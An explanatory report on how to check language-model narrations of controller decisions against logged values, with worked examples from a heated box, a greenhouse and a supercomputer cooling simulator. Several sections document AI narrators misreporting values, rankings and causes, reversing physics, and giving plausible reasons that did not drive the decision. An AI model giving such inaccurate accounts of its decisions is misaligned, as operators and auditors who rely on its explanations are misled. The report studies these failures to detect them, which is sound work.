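# Generic and Grounded Explanations of Control Decisions by Language Models: How to Check, Score and Improve Them

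## What a narration of a control decision is and how it can fail

An automatic controller is a device or program that measures some part of the world and adjusts equipment to keep it in a desired condition. Examples include a thermostat and the software that opens and closes cooling valves in a data centre. Controllers produce logs of numbers, which are slow to read, so engineers have begun to give those numbers to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text on request) and have it explain in a few sentences what the controller did and why. This explanation is called a narration. A narration may be right, but it can also sound expert while citing no measured values, stating a wrong value, or giving a reason that played no part in the decision.

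### The control loop and its record

A closed box contains a thermometer, a heater, and a fan that draws in cooler air from the room. Once a minute, a controller reads the thermometer, picks a heater level between 0 (off) and 1 (full power), and switches the fan on or off. The temperature changes, the controller reads it again, and the cycle, called a control loop, repeats.

The *state* is the set of values the controller receives at one moment, here the temperatures of the box and the room. The *action* is the set of values it sends out, here the heater level and fan setting. The *setpoint* is the target temperature. A *limit* is a value the temperature must not cross. The temperature may stay slightly off the setpoint for a while, but crossing a limit counts as a failure. The *record* is everything the system logs for one decision: the state, action, limits, targets and any forecast the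 controller used.

Controllers choose their actions in different ways. The simplest follow a fixed rule, such as turning on the fan at half a degree above the setpoint. A *trained policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action and that got its internal settings from trial and error instead of from an engineer. *Model predictive control* is an optimiser that plans ahead and repeats. At each step it solves a problem of this form:

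$$\text{choose } a_0,\dots,a_{N-1} \text{ to minimise } \; C(s_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(s_k,a_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1}=F(s_k,a_k,w_k), \quad h(s_k,a_k,w_k)\le 0$$

$N$ is the number of steps in the plan, $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps from now ($s_0$ is the measured state), $a_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is the forecast of outside influences such as sunshine. The function $F$ is a model of how the plant responds, $c$ is the cost of each step (for example, distance from the setpoint plus energy), $C$ is a cost on the plan's final state, and $h$ expresses the limits. The controller carries out only the first action, $a_0$. A minute later it measures the state and solves the problem again.

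When a controller plans ahead, some of its decisions can look odd to an observer. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, give the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. Forecast sunshine would raise the temperature to 28 °C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling at once. The forecast and the limit explain this decision, which an observer couldn't work out from the current temperature alone. A trained policy may have no written objective or limits that could explain its decisions. Naagarajan and colleagues therefore restrict their explanation method to controllers with an accessible optimisation problem and leave learned black boxes to future work.

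### Two places for the language model

In one arrangement, the language model explains a decision that another controller has already made. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. An optimiser picks the pressure and the roll speed. A separate calculation splits each change of setting into contributions from the inputs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 turns these into a paragraph for the operators who have to act on it. In the paper's sample, the pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar. A slightly coarser product target lowers it by about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore raises it by about 0.5 bar.

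That is good, checkable prose. But the paragraph ends by calling both changes "small, stable, and well within operating limits" without giving any limits. This is probably true, since the settings listed beside the text show the pressure at 70% of its range, but an operator with only the paragraph could not confirm it.

Other systems divide the work in much the same way. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), a language model interprets computed importance values for a pendulum controller. In Naagarajan and colleagues' system, GPT-4o only writes up evidence that other software assembles.

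In the other arrangement, the language model is the controller. It receives the state in words and returns an action with an explanation. *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line* (Waseem, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to assign robots to machines, and *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) used language models to control a real heated box. An example in *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) starts with a box at 27 °C, a target of 30 °C and a request to limit fan use. The language model tries four heater levels in a prediction tool, chooses full heat with the fan off, and adds a short rationale. The rationale mentions the target but none of the four predictions, so a reader would not learn that full heat gets the box only to 28.97 °C by the end of the planning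 period.

Where to find the true reason for an action depends on what chose it. If an optimiser chose the action, the reason lies in its costs, limits and forecast, and an engineer can change one of these and run the optimiser again. If a language model chose it, the reason lies inside the same network that wrote the explanation, and researchers disagree about how much of it the network can report. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no access to the process behind their own outputs, and that asking for an explanation may alter the decision.

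Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by measuring whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict that model's answer to a slightly altered question. The explanations helped for all 18 models, closing between 11 and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones, which suggests that the models have some self-knowledge. Still, between 5 and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The questions were two-way choices, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and none involved a control loop, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the explanations of a language model running a heater.

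### Four properties of a narration

A *claim* is the smallest statement in a narration that can be true or false by itself. "The box was at 26.3 °C" is one claim.

*Accuracy to the record* is the share of the narration's checkable claims that agree with the record. *Coverage* is the share of decision-relevant facts that the narration states correctly. *Faithfulness to the controller* is whether the stated reason determined the action. *Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds the narration, whether or not it is true.

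The contrast between faithful and plausible explanations is older than today's language models. Later papers keep citing the version that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where they credited earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They warned that confusing the two is dangerous, as when a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. A reader's approval measures plausibility instead, and even that depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the flaw.

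Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to measure that degree as an open problem.

### One decision, four narrations

Suppose a model predictive controller runs the heated box and plans ten minutes ahead. The record for 14:00 follows (all figures are invented).

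| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature in the box | 26.3 °C |
| Temperature in the room | 21.0 °C |
| Setpoint | 26.0 °C |
| Upper limit | 28.0 °C |
| Forecast | direct sunlight on the box from 14:03 |
| Predicted temperature at 14:10 with no change of action | 28.9 °C |
| Previous action | heater 0.30, fan off |
| New action | heater 0, fan on |

Suppose an engineer also reruns the controller on the same state with the sunlight removed from the forecast. It now trims the heater to 0.25 and leaves the fan off. So the fan came on because of the predicted breach of the limit, and the present error of 0.3 °C would not have been enough.

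A grounded narration of this decision might run:

> At 14:00 the box was at 26.3 °C, 0.3 °C above its setpoint of 26.0 °C. Forecast sunlight would have heated it to 28.9 °C by 14:10, above the 28.0 °C limit, so the controller cut the heater from 0.30 to 0 and switched on the fan.

A generic one:

> The controller adjusted the heater and the fan to maintain stable conditions and an optimal balance between temperature and energy use.

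One that is specific but wrong:

> At 14:00 the box was at 23.6 °C, 2.4 °C below its setpoint of 26.0 °C. Forecast sunlight would have taken it to 29.8 °C by 14:10, over the limit of 28.0 °C, so the controller cut the heater from 0.30 to 0 and switched on the fan.

And one that is accurate but gives the wrong reason:

> At 14:00 the box was at 26.3 °C, 0.3 °C above its 26.0 °C setpoint, so the controller cut the heater from 0.30 to 0 and switched on the fan to remove the error. The cooling will also help with forecast sunlight, which would have taken the box to 28.9 °C by 14:10, above the 28.0 °C limit.

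For coverage, we count six facts as important: the current temperature, the limit, the sunlight, the predicted temperature, the change in heater level and the switching of the fan.

| Narration | Accuracy to the record | Coverage | Is the stated reason the controller's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 9 of 9 claims | 6 of 6 facts | Yes |
| Generic | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | Too vague to test |
| Specific but wrong | 6 of 9 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
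| Accurate, wrong reason | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 | No |

The generic narration is perfectly accurate because its only two checkable claims, that the heater changed and that the fan changed, are both true. But it lacks coverage, and it gives no reason specific enough to be false. Scoring narrations on accuracy alone therefore rewards writers for leaving things out.

The specific but wrong text has swapped digits, 23.6 for 26.3 and 29.8 for 28.9, and the first swap also turns "above" into "below". Each of these errors is a *misreport*, a claim that the record contradicts. The text's reason is still correct, so a reader who cared only about the "why" would learn more from it than from the accurate text with the wrong reason. Comparing the accurate text with the log reveals no errors. It even mentions the true cause, but as a side benefit, and only the second run of the controller exposes the switch.

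Naagarajan and colleagues report a milder case of this from their greenhouse, where the heating came on at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME, a widely used tool that estimates which inputs influenced an output, attributed the heating to low temperatures inside and outside. Both temperatures were low, but the controller was heating to prevent a forecast drop to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the greenhouse's minimum of 18 °C.

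Plausibility has no column because readers have to judge it, and no readers rated this invented example. All four texts are fluent, and someone without the log might well be satisfied with the generic one. Readers can also have sensible reasons to prefer less detail. The three experts who reviewed Darm and colleagues' narrations skipped the detailed breakdowns, wanted the recommendation first, and preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar".

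### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Papers use the word "faithfulness" for two different things, and the difference can reverse the meaning of a result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both meanings. In research on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it, which is similar to accuracy to the record. In research on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is faithfulness to the controller.

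Both can appear in a single paper. Naagarajan and colleagues promise "faithful" explanations in their abstract, meaning explanations that give the controller's real grounds. Their results then include a faithfulness score that measures how closely a text reproduces the observations supplied with it. On the greenhouse cases, their own method scores 0.312 on this measure, while a simpler baseline scores a perfect 1.000. On a separate measure of whether the explanation identifies the true cause, their method scores higher than the baseline, at 0.478 to 0.357. They explain that a forecast can be the real cause and yet be absent from the current sensor readings, so mentioning it lowers the faithfulness score. This penalty results from defining the log too narrowly. The forecast belongs in the log, and when it is included, a narration can cite it without losing accuracy.

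The meaning of a paper's faithfulness score depends on what the text was compared with. Even a strict comparison with logged values cannot show that the stated reason influenced the controller's decision.

### Who relies on these texts

Plant operators are the closest readers of a narration. They override controllers, retune them and switch them off, and for this reason *Why LLMs need to explain themselves*, a post by a control researcher, places them inside the loop. The post argues that a convincing but false explanation is worse than none, because it gives the operator a wrong picture of the plant. In the heated box, for example, an operator who believes that the fan responds to errors of 0.3 °C, and who finds the fan a nuisance, may raise the setpoint slightly to keep it quiet. When the fan still starts on the next sunny afternoon, the operator may conclude that it is faulty and turn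 it off by hand, and the box would overheat within minutes.

The stakes are larger in electricity control rooms. *eGridGPT*, a US national laboratory report, proposed a language model that suggests actions to grid operators. By 2026, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a vendor's account, language-model agents were in production at California's grid operator. They review requests to take equipment out of service, and human reviewers make the final decision. A reviewer who trusts a wrong figure could approve the removal of equipment that the grid cannot spare. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), on transmission control rooms, treats invented outputs and inconsistent arithmetic as incompatible with safety-critical decision support.

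The US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC (2025), wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies for the owners of plants and infrastructure. The agencies warn that giving decision makers false information could lead to unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts, though they do not count actual incidents. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. A narrator that only explains another controller's decisions follows this advice, unless an operator bases a safety decision on its explanation.

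CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that AI decisions that are hard to trace or explain complicate regulatory audits. An auditor usually asks long after the event why the fan came on at 14:00 that day. The generic narration would fit every minute in the log, so the auditor has to go back to the numbers, if they still exist.

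## Checking a single narration against the logged numbers

An auditor who still has the logged numbers can check a narration by hand. The auditor splits the text into claims, sorts them by type, finds the logged values that bear on each, compares them within a tolerance fixed beforehand, and records a verdict. This check reveals errors even in a published narration that an expert reviewer had praised.

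### Splitting the text and labelling the claims

One sentence often contains several claims. For example, "Forecast sunlight would have heated the box to 28.9 °C, above the 28.0 °C limit, so the controller switched on the fan" contains a predicted value, a comparison with a limit, an action and a cause. Any of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

Researchers who check facts in ordinary prose split it in the same way, usually with a language model. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) turns each claim into a short sentence that makes sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns. If a sentence mixes generic language with a specific fact, only the fact is kept. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but someone checking a narration is also looking for generic language, so it should stay on the list and get its own verdict.

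Some sentences can be read in two ways. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticizes earlier splitting methods for ignoring ambiguity or assuming that context can always resolve it. Writing out both readings and testing each is safer.

Six labels cover most of what narrations contain, and each label tells the checker what to look up.

| Type of claim | Example | What to look up | Test |
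|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value | The box was at 26.3 °C | The logged value and its unit | Same number after rounding |
| Ranking | Branch 3 gets the most coolant | The values for every branch | Sort them |
| Threshold | Temperatures are within limits | Each value and the limit | Compare each one |
| Direction of change | The controller raised the setpoint | The values before and after | Subtract |
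| Cause | The fan came on because of the forecast | The supposed reason and the known effect of the action | Is the reason true, and does the action work in that direction? |
| Background | Efficient cooling benefits society | Usually nothing in the record | Could any logged value make it false? |

The label "cause" departs from how others sort claims. *SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides claims about scientific tables and figures into central ones, such as values and rankings, and background ones, such as mechanisms and motives. It accepts background claims unless the evidence contradicts them, because a table can show that a method ranks first without showing why. But an operator reads a narration to learn why a decision was made, so causes can't be treated as background here.

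Their results support splitting the claim. They used pairs of examples that shared a claim, with evidence that supported it in one and refuted it in the other. When asked for a direct verdict, the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B judged both examples correctly in 62.7% of the table pairs. This rose to 67.4% when it first split the claim and tied each part to particular cells. Swapped rows and columns remained difficult, so an automated check may miss a narration that gives one branch's reading to another, which is the same kind of mistake.

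### Finding the evidence and fixing a tolerance

For each claim about a table, Wang and colleagues note the row, the column heading, the value and the unit. The same method works for logs. Units need particular care, because a controller may log 315.45 K where the narration has 42.3 °C, which is the same temperature.

The next question is how close is close enough. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for verifying the figures in a model's answer, includes three rules that suit narrations. Let $v^*$ be the logged value and $\hat v$ the number in the text, converted to the same unit:

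$$\text{exact: } \hat v = v^* \qquad \text{rounded: } \mathrm{round}_d(\hat v)=\mathrm{round}_d(v^*) \qquad \text{approximate: } |\hat v - v^*| \le \max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$$

Here $d$ is a number of decimal places, $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a percentage margin. The approximate rule applies only if the text contains a word such as "about". For the rounded rule, the natural choice of $d$ is the number of decimal places in the narrated value, so a reading of 40.89 °C matches "40.9" but not "40.8".

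*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses a cruder rule for comparing numbers that is easy to apply by eye. If two numbers have the same number of digits, any difference is an error. If one has fewer digits, it may be a rounding of the other. Under this rule, 100 matches 100.1, but 110 does not match 100.

*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which scores descriptions of time series, uses a much looser tolerance and accepts a stated maximum that is off by up to 20%. That may be enough for describing the general shape of a curve, but in a cooling log it would accept "34 °C" for a reading of 42 °C, even with a limit of 40 °C between them. The paper's practice of fixing a separate tolerance for each quantity in advance is worth copying, because it prevents anyone from loosening a tolerance later to make a text pass.

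Percentage tolerances are also unreliable for temperatures, because their size depends on the unit. One per cent of 42.30 °C is 0.42 degrees, while one per cent of the same temperature in kelvin, 315.45 K, is 3.15 degrees. A fixed margin in degrees avoids this. A claim about a threshold must be checked against the unrounded reading, since a box at 28.04 °C is over a limit of 28.00 °C even though both round to 28.0.

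### Four verdicts

A claim is *supported* if it matches the record and *contradicted* if it conflicts with the record. It is *uncheckable* if settling it requires a value missing from the record, and *empty* if no logged value could make it false as worded. For example, "The controller raised the setpoint" is uncheckable if the record lacks the previous setpoint, and "This aligns with best practice" is empty.

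Many automatic checkers have only two verdicts. Wang and colleagues count a claim as refuted if any central part is contradicted, missing or unclear, and *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) has a similar rule for compound claims. For a plant, this loses useful information, because a contradicted claim means the narrator needs fixing, while an uncheckable one may only mean that more data should be logged.

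*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), which covers checking computer-written reports by hand, has separate categories for incorrect numbers, incorrect words and statements that annotators cannot check. In its reports on games, the uncheckable statements tended to need data from previous games, which the writing system never had. Claims that a setpoint was "raised" or "lowered" have the same problem because they depend on its previous value.

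A further label is "misleading", which *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) uses for a fact that is technically true but omits something important or distorts the context. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) also includes it in its judge model's instructions. The label works best as a note added to "supported", because deciding which omissions matter takes judgement.

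The log can refute a stated cause by showing that the supposed reason is false or that the action has the opposite effect. As the heated box example showed, the log alone can't confirm a cause, so the best verdict it can support is "not contradicted".

### Tests for "stable", "balanced" and "optimal"

Most vague adjectives can be checked if someone supplies the missing numbers, which a narrator's designers can do once for the whole plant.

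"Stable" is a statement about a period, so it needs a series of readings, a time window $W$ and a permitted band $b$:

$$\max_{t \in W} T_t - \min_{t \in W} T_t \le b$$

Suppose the heated box reads 26.1, 26.3, 26.0 and 26.2 °C. The spread is 0.3 °C, so the temperature counts as stable with a band of 0.5 °C but not with a band of 0.2 °C. A single reading can't pass, because it has no spread to measure. A short window can also miss slow drift. A box that warms by 0.1 °C a minute rises 0.4 °C across five one-minute readings, so it would count as stable with a band of 0.5 °C, yet it would be 6 °C hotter after an hour. A second test on the overall trend detects this drift.

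Checking words that describe trends also requires the whole series. In an example from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a model wrote in a caption that an index "increased steadily", although the index had dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. Subtracting each value from the next would have exposed both drops. The caption also put the peak in 2018 instead of 2017, an error that a search for the largest value would have caught.

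"Balanced" has at least three meanings in cooling. It can mean that every branch gets an equal share of coolant, or that each gets a share in proportion to its heat. For the proportional meaning, let $f_j$ be branch $j$'s share of the coolant and $p_j$ its share of the heat. The test is

$$\max_j |f_j - p_j| \le b$$

with $b$ set at, say, 0.05. The third meaning, a balance between temperature and energy, is a claim about priorities and needs the weights that the controller puts on each.

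"Optimal" demands the most. It needs an objective $J$ that gives each action a cost, a set $A$ of permitted actions, and evidence that

$$J(a) \le J(a') \quad \text{for every } a' \text{ in } A$$

where $a$ is the action taken. Without an objective the word is empty. With an objective but no evaluated alternatives, it is uncheckable until somebody evaluates some. The language model that tried four heater levels in a prediction tool could truthfully have called its choice the best of the four. "Optimal" would also have covered all the levels it never tried.

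Words of degree fall in between. Wang and colleagues treat "highest", "all" and "only" strictly, since one counterexample refutes them, but accept "slightly" or "similar" when describing a table if the direction and size of the difference fit. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* interprets "substantial" relative to the scale of the results. A fixed number is better in a control room, because 2 °C may be a slight difference in a warehouse but a serious one in a server.

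### Narrations from a supercomputer's cooling system

Published narrations rarely come with the numbers behind them, but *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The paper presents a detailed simulator of the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each simulated cabinet holds three groups of servers, called blade groups, each with its own branch of coolant. A trained policy receives the temperature and heat load of the three groups and chooses how to split the coolant between the branches, the temperature at which the coolant should arrive (the supply setpoint) and the pump flow. A language model then explains the choice, though the paper does not name the model used for these examples.

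The main text prints two such narrations with the state, the action and a human expert's comment. The experts judged whether the explanation fit the state and action, accounted for every part of the action, and was factually correct. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation*, a page of the project's documentation, reprints both with some step-by-step examples.

The value-by-value comparisons below are this report's own, made by setting the paper's printed numbers beside its printed texts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Environment Implementation* gives the units of the state as kelvin and watts. The two examples give no units for the setpoint and the flow, so °C and kg/s are inferred from an appendix that gives those units for the same two quantities.

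### A hot cabinet within "tolerable bounds"

In the first example, the logged temperatures are 315.45, 314.04 and 311.25 K. Subtracting 273.15 gives degrees Celsius. The heat loads are 46,806.57, 46,806.57 and 31,632.4 W, which total 125,245.54 W. Branch 3 therefore has 31,632.4 / 125,245.54 = 25.3% of the heat.

| Branch | Temperature | Heat load | Share of heat | Share of coolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
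| 1 | 42.3 °C | 46.8 kW | 37.4% | 24% |
| 2 | 40.9 °C | 46.8 kW | 37.4% | 35% |
| 3 | 38.1 °C | 31.6 kW | 25.3% | 41% |

The policy also chose a supply setpoint of 40.95 and a flow of 24.66. The narration breaks into ten claims.

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures are "within tolerable bounds" | Threshold | 42.3 and 40.9 °C are above 40 °C | Contradicted |
| The setpoint is 40.95 | Copied value | 40.95 | Supported |
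| The agent increased it | Direction of change | No previous setpoint | Uncheckable |
| It did so to save energy | Cause | No energy term in this policy's reward | Uncheckable, doubtful |
| Branch 3 gets the most coolant | Ranking | 0.41 against 0.35 and 0.24 | Supported |
| The split targets demand | Cause | Branch 3 has the least heat and is the coolest | Contradicted |
| The split avoids unnecessary cooling | Cause | 41% of the coolant for 25.3% of the heat | Contradicted, if need means heat |
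| The approach supports environmental standards | Background | No standard named | Empty |
| It ensures uptime | Background | No data on uptime | Uncheckable |
| Lower cooling overheads benefit society | Background | None possible | Empty |

The 40 °C limit comes from the paper. Naug and colleagues count how often blade groups stay between 20 and 40 °C, which they call the ideal range. A temperature may be tolerable without being ideal, but the narration gives no other bound, and without one "tolerable" could describe almost any reading. One of the appendix's narrations also describes 44.58, 41.27 and 42.7 °C as "consistently high temperatures".

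The mismatch over demand is harder to excuse. According to the paper, an ideal policy would open each valve in proportion to its group's heat. Here branch 1 is the hottest and ties for the highest load, but it gets the least coolant. Per kilowatt of heat, branch 3 gets about two and a half times as much as branch 1 (0.41 / 0.253 against 0.24 / 0.374). The policy may have made a poor choice, and a narration that compared the shares would have alerted the operator to it.

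The energy claim is less clear-cut. Warmer coolant does save energy, which is why the paper's rule-based comparison controller drifts towards it. But the blade-group policy was not rewarded for saving energy in training. Its reward is the negative sum of the blade temperatures, and a separate policy for the cooling towers has the energy reward. We can't tell from the reward alone why the blade-group policy picked 40.95 here.

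The setpoint is also odd because, if the unit is °C, coolant that reached it would heat two of the three groups it is supposed to cool, which are at 40.9 and 38.1 °C. The rule-based controller never goes above 30 °C. Perhaps the policy erred, or perhaps the inferred unit is wrong. An engineer would want to know about either problem, but the narration doesn't mention the discrepancy.

The expert wrote that the text correctly attributed the higher setpoint to "moderate temperatures", but complained that it did not explain the coolant split. The text does give a reason for the split, but that reason is false.

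### Cooling that shifts away from the busiest branch

The other narration in the main text received a better review. The temperatures convert to 34.05, 33.59 and 36.62 °C, all within the ideal range, and the heat loads add up to 100,019.18 W.

| Branch | Temperature | Heat load | Share of heat | Share of coolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 °C | 21.6 kW | 21.6% | 19% |
| 2 | 33.6 °C | 44.8 kW | 44.8% | 61% |
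| 3 | 36.6 °C | 33.7 kW | 33.7% | 20% |

According to the narration, branch 2 is relatively cool, which lets the controller redistribute cooling "toward more loaded or hotter branches". Branch 2 is the coolest by about half a degree, so the claim about its temperature is supported. But it is misleading because the narration omits that branch 2 has the highest load and receives 61% of the coolant, which is probably why it is cool.

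The redistribution claim has two parts, one about load and one about temperature. The logged numbers contradict the part about load, because no branch is more loaded than branch 2. Branches 1 and 3 are hotter, but together they get only 39% of the coolant. The record lacks the previous valve positions, so the policy could have cut branch 2 from an even larger share. But the narration mentions no such cut, and a reader would believe that branch 2 was getting less coolant than the others when it was getting about three times as much as either.

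The narration's setpoint of 22.39 and flow of 25.52 match the logged action exactly. The claim that the decision "maximizes performance-per-watt" cannot be checked, because the record contains no measure of computing performance and no results from other actions for comparison. The claim that the decision aligns with global decarbonisation is too vague to check.

The text then recommends cutting branch 1 to 0.1 and giving "the rest" to branch 3 because of its higher workload. "The rest" is ambiguous, so each reading needs its own test. If it means all the remaining coolant, branch 3 gets 0.9 and the busiest branch gets none, which would be dangerous. If it means only the coolant taken from branch 1, branch 3 rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

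Even the sensible reading takes coolant from the wrong branch. Branch 1 gets 19% of the coolant for 21.6% of the heat, already slightly less than its proportional share, and would drop to less than half that share. Branch 2 has the surplus, with 61% of the coolant for 44.8% of the heat. The stated reason is that branch 3 has a higher workload, which is true compared with branch 1 (33.7 against 21.6 kW) but not with branch 2. Moving coolant from branch 2 to branch 3 would bring the split closer to the paper's own ideal, though only a simulator run could show how much the temperatures would improve.

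The expert called this "one of the better examples" because it explains the actions for all three blade groups, and also praised the recommendation. The text does mention all three, but its main explanation conflicts with the numbers printed directly above it, which a check for completeness alone would miss. One comment is little evidence about expert reviewers in general.

### Small slips and one reversal

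An appendix to the paper has more narrations of the same policy. Several copy their numbers correctly and then get the order wrong.

| Coolant shares, branches 1 to 3 | Branch favoured according to the narration | Branch with the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27, 0.36, 0.37 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.29, 0.36, 0.35 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 | 2 | 1 and 2, tied |
| 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | 2 | 1 |

The tie might disappear with more decimals, so a lenient checker would call that one uncheckable. In the other three, the error is a hundredth of the flow, about 0.3 kg/s, which hardly matters for the cooling but matters more for trust in the text. In the last row, the narration calls branch 2 the most stressed and presents its 0.35 as emphasis reflecting the load, although branch 1 has 0.36.

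The second row has a worse problem. According to its narration, power is notably high only on branch 1, but that branch gets the smallest share, 0.29, and the text never mentions this.

The same narration gives the flow as 28.11 kg/s, but the action was 27.87 kg/s, a difference of 0.24 kg/s, or 0.9%. Whether this counts as an error depends on the tolerance. A 20% tolerance would accept it, but the rounding rules make it an error because both numbers have four digits and the text doesn't say "about". The strict verdict is right in this case, because the narrator had the exact figure and only needed to copy it. No other action in the appendix has a flow of 28.11 kg/s, though someone may have mistyped the number when compiling the table.

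In another narration the supply temperature "is elevated to 29.42 °C (Medium) to handle heat stress". The number is correct and the physics is backwards. In the paper's model, the heat that passes from a server into the coolant is

$$Q = G\,(T_{\text{server}} - T_{\text{coolant}})$$

where $G$ depends on the coolant and its flow. Warmer coolant shrinks the difference and removes less heat. Take a blade group at 42 °C, as an illustration. Raising the coolant from 27.42 to 29.42 °C cuts the difference from 14.58 to 12.58 degrees, so at the same flow the coolant carries away about 14% less heat. The paper's rule-based controller does the reverse and lowers the setpoint when servers need more cooling. A checker who only matched numbers would pass this sentence, which is why the test for causes includes the direction of the effect.

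Readers could easily check the labels "Low" and "Medium" if the paper printed the boundary between them. The appendix labels a setpoint of 27.09 °C "Low" and setpoints from 27.29 to 29.42 °C "Medium", which is consistent with a single boundary somewhere between 27.09 and 27.29 °C.

Naug and colleagues criticise these narrations, observing that some draw inferences without explaining the valve values and that none explains more than the valve for the branch with the highest heat. They do not mention the wrong flow, the wrong rankings or the reversed effect of the supply temperature.

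### "Stable" beside a gap of 13.6 degrees

Another appendix has longer narrations of a five-cabinet system by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their errors show what to look for, but both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the errors are little evidence of how often current models go wrong.

The two texts appear to describe the same state. Both put cabinet 5 at 26.38 °C, the cooling towers at a very low level, and the energy-efficiency score at 0.6166. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Agentic Explainable Control* also presents them side by side as one scenario. The paper does not print the state itself, so the texts can only be compared with each other.

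According to Llama's longest narration, the system is maintaining "a stable operating temperature" and the temperatures are relatively uniform. The narration describes cabinet 5 as the hottest because of a higher workload, but a few lines later it describes the workload as roughly even across all five cabinets. It also claims that the low tower setting has made the system slightly warmer than ideal. It refers to consistent operation "over the past several months", although according to the paper the models received only the observations and corresponding actions.

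Qwen's account of cabinet 5 adds the value that Llama's lacks, a goal of 39.99 °C. The arithmetic is 26.38 − 39.99 = −13.61, and Qwen's text has −13.62 K, a difference that rounding of the two inputs can explain. Two other cabinets are 7.93 and 7.81 K below their goals. If these figures are right, the hottest cabinet in Llama's account is far too cold, and "slightly warmer than ideal" has the direction wrong. Llama's text also has setpoints that keep all cabinets at a uniform temperature. In another of Qwen's narrations the goals run from 20.7 °C for cabinet 1 to 39.9 °C for cabinet 5, a range of more than 19 degrees. (By ordinary rounding, 39.99 should have become 40.0.)

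A cabinet can hold steady at the wrong temperature, so "stable" might be true even when the cabinet is not close to its goal. Stability and closeness to the goal need separate tests, and a reader who sees only "stable" will tend to assume both.

Qwen's narrations include figures, which makes them much easier to check, but they also have problems. The shortest mentions only "minor deviations". The medium one treats cabinet 5's shortfall as a sign of possible undercooling. The longest treats it as a sign of overcooling, which is the sensible reading because the cabinet is 13.6 degrees below its goal.

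Based on that reading, the longest text recommends running the cooling towers harder to "improve heat rejection capacity and reduce unnecessary overcooling". More heat rejection makes colder water available to the cabinets, so unless another control compensated, an operator who followed the advice would use extra energy and push cabinet 5 further from its goal.

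## Why language models write vague or wrong narrations

At least six things lead a language model to write a vague or wrong narration. The model may handle numbers badly, repeat textbook knowledge that doesn't fit the plant, pad the text to reach a requested length, or guess because its training rewarded guessing. The prompt may also contain scaled values without units, or lack the values that an explanation needs. Several of these can affect the same narration, but it helps to tell them apart because a stronger model fixes only some of them.

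### Five models run a heated box

Østensen and colleagues printed the explanations of five language models beside the logged temperatures, so readers can check one against the other. The models were Gemma-3 1B, Phi-4 Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o. The first four have 1, 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4o is probably larger. Each model controlled the temperature of a 50 by 50 by 60 cm box for about six hours. Every minute it received the box temperature, the room temperature and a setpoint that changed over time, and returned a heater level, a fan setting and a short explanation. In further runs, the prompt made minimizing heater use or fan use the first priority. Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o also had runs with a tool that predicted the next ten minutes.

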